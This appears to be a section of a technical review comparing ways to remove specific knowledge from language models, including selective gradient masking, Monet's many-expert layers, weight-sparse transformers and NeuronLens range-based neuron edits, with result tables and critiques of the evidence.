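Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, addressed the missing direction with selective gradient masking. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and reserved 64 of the 4,096 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads in every block for biology. Training on biology articles, 3.7% of the text, updated only the reserved weights. For a tenth of the other articles, they ran the model with the reserved weights set to zero, so the rest of the network had to learn to work without them. Training on the remaining articles updated all the weights. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

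Differences in loss are hard to interpret, so Shilov and colleagues converted them into differences in computation. They fitted a curve $\ell = \alpha C^{-\beta}$ relating the loss $\ell$ of ordinary models to their training computation $C$, then used it to find how much computation an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. A penalty of 38% means the ordinary model would need 38% less than the full amount of training computation. A negative penalty means the model did better than the ordinary one.

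| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Filtering out biology | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Filtering out biology and related fields | 96% | 67% | −15% |

Filtering does better on general knowledge partly because it uses the saved computation to train on more general text. But when Shilov and colleagues compared checkpoints with equal loss on general knowledge, masking had removed more biology than either filter. The 38% penalty on related fields is harder to judge. Filtering out only biology carries a 7% penalty on those fields because knowing biology helps with medicine, and no separation of neurons could avoid such a loss. Some of the remaining penalty may come from losing biology that the model would otherwise have learned from medical articles, which the method is meant to remove.

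The removal was also hard to undo. Shilov and colleagues had to fine-tune the masked model on 92 million tokens of biology before it matched an ordinary model on the subject. A model trained on data with the biology filtered out needed 85 million tokens, and one treated with RMU needed only 13 million.

They also tested two versions that separated the weights less strictly. In one, biology text could update every down-projection and the corresponding output weights in attention. In the other, it could also update the rest of the attention weights. Both versions ended training with lower loss on general and related knowledge, but removed less biology at any given level of general loss. This would be expected if sharing weights makes it harder to remove some knowledge without damaging the rest.

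However, the deletion removed less than it appears to in the table. The biology penalty was already 85% before deletion, so the model had never learned much biology. A looser version, with 256 reserved neurons and shared embeddings and down-projections, had a penalty of 30% before deletion and 88% after. This version is better evidence that deleting a few neurons can remove knowledge the model had.

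*Beyond Data Filtering* also gives good evidence of absorption. In a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) had no label. After the deletion, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about one million Spanish tokens. The leakage fell as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

These methods control learning from the start of training, but *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the idea to an existing model with removable parts. Hazardous text updates only the removable parts, and general text trains the original parts while the removable ones are switched off. The hazardous knowledge in the original parts is then supposed to decay.

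### A layer with 262,144 experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each MLP block with several smaller, removable ones called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Features that never occur together can use different experts. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that a single neuron in such a model often identifies a concept almost as well as a larger group of neurons does, while in ordinary models this usually takes the group. This finding concerns detection and doesn't show what happens after an ablation.

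Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) took the design much further in *Monet*, with 262,144 experts in every layer. Storing that many separate experts would take too much memory, so they built each one from two halves and trained 512 versions of each half, which gives 512 × 512 combinations. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, all the experts in a layer share only 8,192 neurons. Each neuron is therefore still part of hundreds of experts, but the router controls which combinations contribute to a given token.

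They assigned an expert to a school or university subject if the router used that expert at least twice as much for that subject as for any other. They then removed one subject's experts and tested the model on all 14 subjects of the MMLU benchmark. For comparison, they suppressed subject-specific neurons in an ordinary Llama-style model of similar size, trained on the same amount of text. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. The shares of experts and the averages were calculated for this report from the published counts and scores.

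| Subject removed | Share of experts | Monet: that subject | Monet: other 13 | Llama: that subject | Llama: other 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 2.5% | −4.66 | −0.42 | −5.09 | −1.18 |
| Business | 1.5% | −4.61 | −0.05 | −5.07 | −1.36 |
| Chemistry | 1.9% | −5.49 | −0.28 | −3.01 | −0.91 |
| Computer science | 1.8% | −1.05 | −0.51 | −0.97 | −0.39 |
| Economics | 1.7% | −2.32 | −0.08 | −5.76 | −1.44 |
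| Engineering | 1.5% | −4.14 | −0.06 | +2.07 | −1.58 |
| Health | 4.0% | −3.21 | +0.04 | −2.48 | −1.04 |
| History | 7.5% | −2.14 | −0.21 | −6.44 | −3.35 |
| Law | 3.0% | −0.81 | −0.20 | −0.72 | −1.07 |
| Mathematics | 1.1% | −3.10 | +0.03 | +1.57 | −0.84 |
| Other | 0.7% | −0.37 | −0.02 | −0.11 | −0.13 |
| Philosophy | 1.7% | −1.50 | −0.24 | −2.15 | −0.90 |
| Physics | 1.4% | −1.20 | −0.28 | −1.05 | −0.63 |
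| Psychology | 1.1% | −2.59 | −0.21 | −2.00 | −0.46 |
| Average | 2.3% | −2.66 | −0.18 | −2.23 | −1.09 |

On average, the two models lost about the same amount on the target subject, but the Llama model lost six times as much as Monet on the other subjects. Part of the difference could come from the size of the removal, since Park and colleagues suppressed an average of 6% of the Llama model's neurons. But when they removed 7.5% of Monet's experts to target history, Monet lost only 0.21 points on the other subjects.

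The benchmark was hard for both models, so individual rows are unreliable. Guessing gives 25%, and before any removal Monet scored 25.3% on mathematics and the Llama model 22.2%. The engineering test has 145 questions, so the Llama model's apparent gain there is only three extra correct answers. Monet kept most of the knowledge the removal was supposed to erase. In biology, for example, its accuracy fell from 40.5% to 35.8%, which leaves about 70% of its margin over guessing.

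Park and colleagues ran the same test on Gemma 2 with SAE features and report that scores fell in all subjects, by about 4 points on average. Nearly all of that drop comes from running the model on the SAE's imperfect copy of its activations, which lowers scores by 3.9 points even when no features are suppressed. Compared with running on the copy alone, suppressing the features lowered scores by only about 0.3 points in the target subject and 0.05 in the others. The test therefore doesn't show that SAE features are less specific than Monet's experts.

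OLMoE, an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, had no experts that met the criterion for specialising in a subject. Removing the experts that were most often the most active on a subject lowered scores by an average of 4.9 points on that subject and 2.2 on the others, about the same ratio as in the Llama model. Dividing a layer into a modest number of experts may therefore not be enough to limit the damage from removing them to the intended subject.

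The effects were much larger in a version of Monet trained on code. Without its Python experts, the model could solve 1.1% of Python problems within 100 attempts, down from 31.6%, while its scores in five other programming languages fell by an average of 1.1 points. By contrast, pruning in ordinary models separated Python poorly from other code. In two of the published completions, the model was asked to complete a Python function but wrote a shell script in one case and a C-style program in the other. The removed experts may have affected the model's choice of language more than its ability to program.

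This specificity reduces performance only slightly. The 1.4-billion-parameter Monet averaged 47.8% on eight benchmarks, compared with 48.4% for the Llama model. Monet also used about 9% more parameters and 8% more computation.

### Transformers with few connections

Another way to limit sharing is to limit the connections between units. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained with most weights forced to zero, so each unit can read from and write to only a few others. Their circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with a similar loss. Ablating the few units in a circuit severely impaired performance on its task, even with the rest of the network intact.

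As with the neuron circuits in Llama 3.1, this doesn't show whether other tasks need the same units. Finding out would require ablations across tasks, like the ones Li and Subramani ran.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the weights remaining in weight-sparse models have a recognisable function on their own, far more than in ordinary models. It says these models keep "some language modeling capability", so the simpler structure reduces performance. Comparing models at equal loss doesn't show this reduction, because an ordinary model can reach the same loss without having most of its weights removed.

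### Training changes more than the sharing

The masking experiments and Monet are good evidence that separating features reduces the collateral damage from removing one. But they can't show how much of the damage in ordinary models comes from superposition, because their training methods also change other things that affect the damage.

Less damage from ablation doesn't necessarily mean that features share neurons less. Selective gradient masking, for instance, regularly runs the network without the reserved neurons. This makes other features less likely to use those neurons, but it also trains later layers to work when the neurons are zero. That training would reduce the damage from unusual activations even if the features overlapped as much as before. In AlexNet, randomly switching off units during training also made ablations less harmful, but it spread information over more units.

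Gradient routing can also suppress the target directly. In the experiment with forest stories, Cloud and colleagues gave the original neurons a weight of −0.75 on the most typical words. The negative sign reverses the learning signal, so training pushed the original neurons to predict those words worse. Some of the later loss on forest stories may come from this push rather than from deleting the neurons that held the knowledge, though Cloud and colleagues' preliminary measurements suggested that the push wasn't the main cause.

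Monet's experts still share neurons heavily. Removing an expert blocks one combination of two halves, but each half still works in other combinations. The specificity of the removal could therefore come mostly from the router, which ordinary MLP layers lack and which lets an edit apply in some contexts but not others.

Separating many features at once may also reduce a network's performance. When Cloud and colleagues routed two halves of an image classifier's 100 classes to different halves of its channels, accuracy fell significantly. They expect that giving many concepts separate regions would make training loss high. Worse performance is expected under superposition, because a network that can't share neurons can represent fewer features. However, this loss of performance doesn't measure ablation damage, since the intact network can use shared neurons with little interference.

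### Editing only part of a neuron's range

One can also make an edit depend on context without retraining the network. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* proposes a method called NeuronLens, which changes a neuron only when its activation is in the range linked to the target concept. To find the range, one records the neuron's activations on examples of the concept and calculates their mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The range is

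$$[\,\mu - \tau\sigma,\ \mu + \tau\sigma\,] ,$$

where a larger $\tau$ includes more of the concept's activations but also more of those from other concepts.

The Python-and-romance neuron shows when this can help. Its activation averages 4 on Python and 3 on romance. Suppose the activations on each topic are normally distributed. The table gives the share of passages on which the edit would change the neuron's activation, as calculated for this report.

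| Edit | Standard deviation | Python passages changed | Romance passages changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ablation | any | 100% | 100% |
| Range with $\tau = 2$ | 0.25 | 95% | 2% |
| Range with $\tau = 2$ | 0.5 | 95% | 50% |
| Range with $\tau = 1$ | 0.5 | 68% | 16% |

The range separates the topics almost perfectly when there is little variation, but as variation increases, the experimenter must accept either more damage to romance or a weaker effect on Python. Even then, the edit is more specific than a partial ablation, which would have to remove 68% of the activation on romance to remove 68% of it on Python.

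*Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that activations for different concepts form distinct distributions with little overlap. It also reports that range-based edits changed the target concept effectively and did substantially less damage to other concepts and to overall performance than masking whole neurons. This comparison is fair only if both kinds of edit affect the target equally.

The method also assumes that the concepts occur separately. If a text contains both Python and romance, and their contributions add up, the neuron's activation is about 7. This is outside the range for Python, so the edit would leave the Python contribution in place. Tests that use only single-label texts wouldn't show this problem.

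Activation ranges also cannot separate hundreds of features on one neuron. In the earlier example with 10,000 features in 1,000 neurons, about 250 features have the same positive weight on any given neuron. Each of them produces an activation of 0.14 when present alone at full strength, so an edit to the range for one would affect all 250. NeuronLens should therefore work best on neurons that carry a few strong features with different typical activations. For features spread thinly over many neurons, an edit has to act on the feature direction instead.
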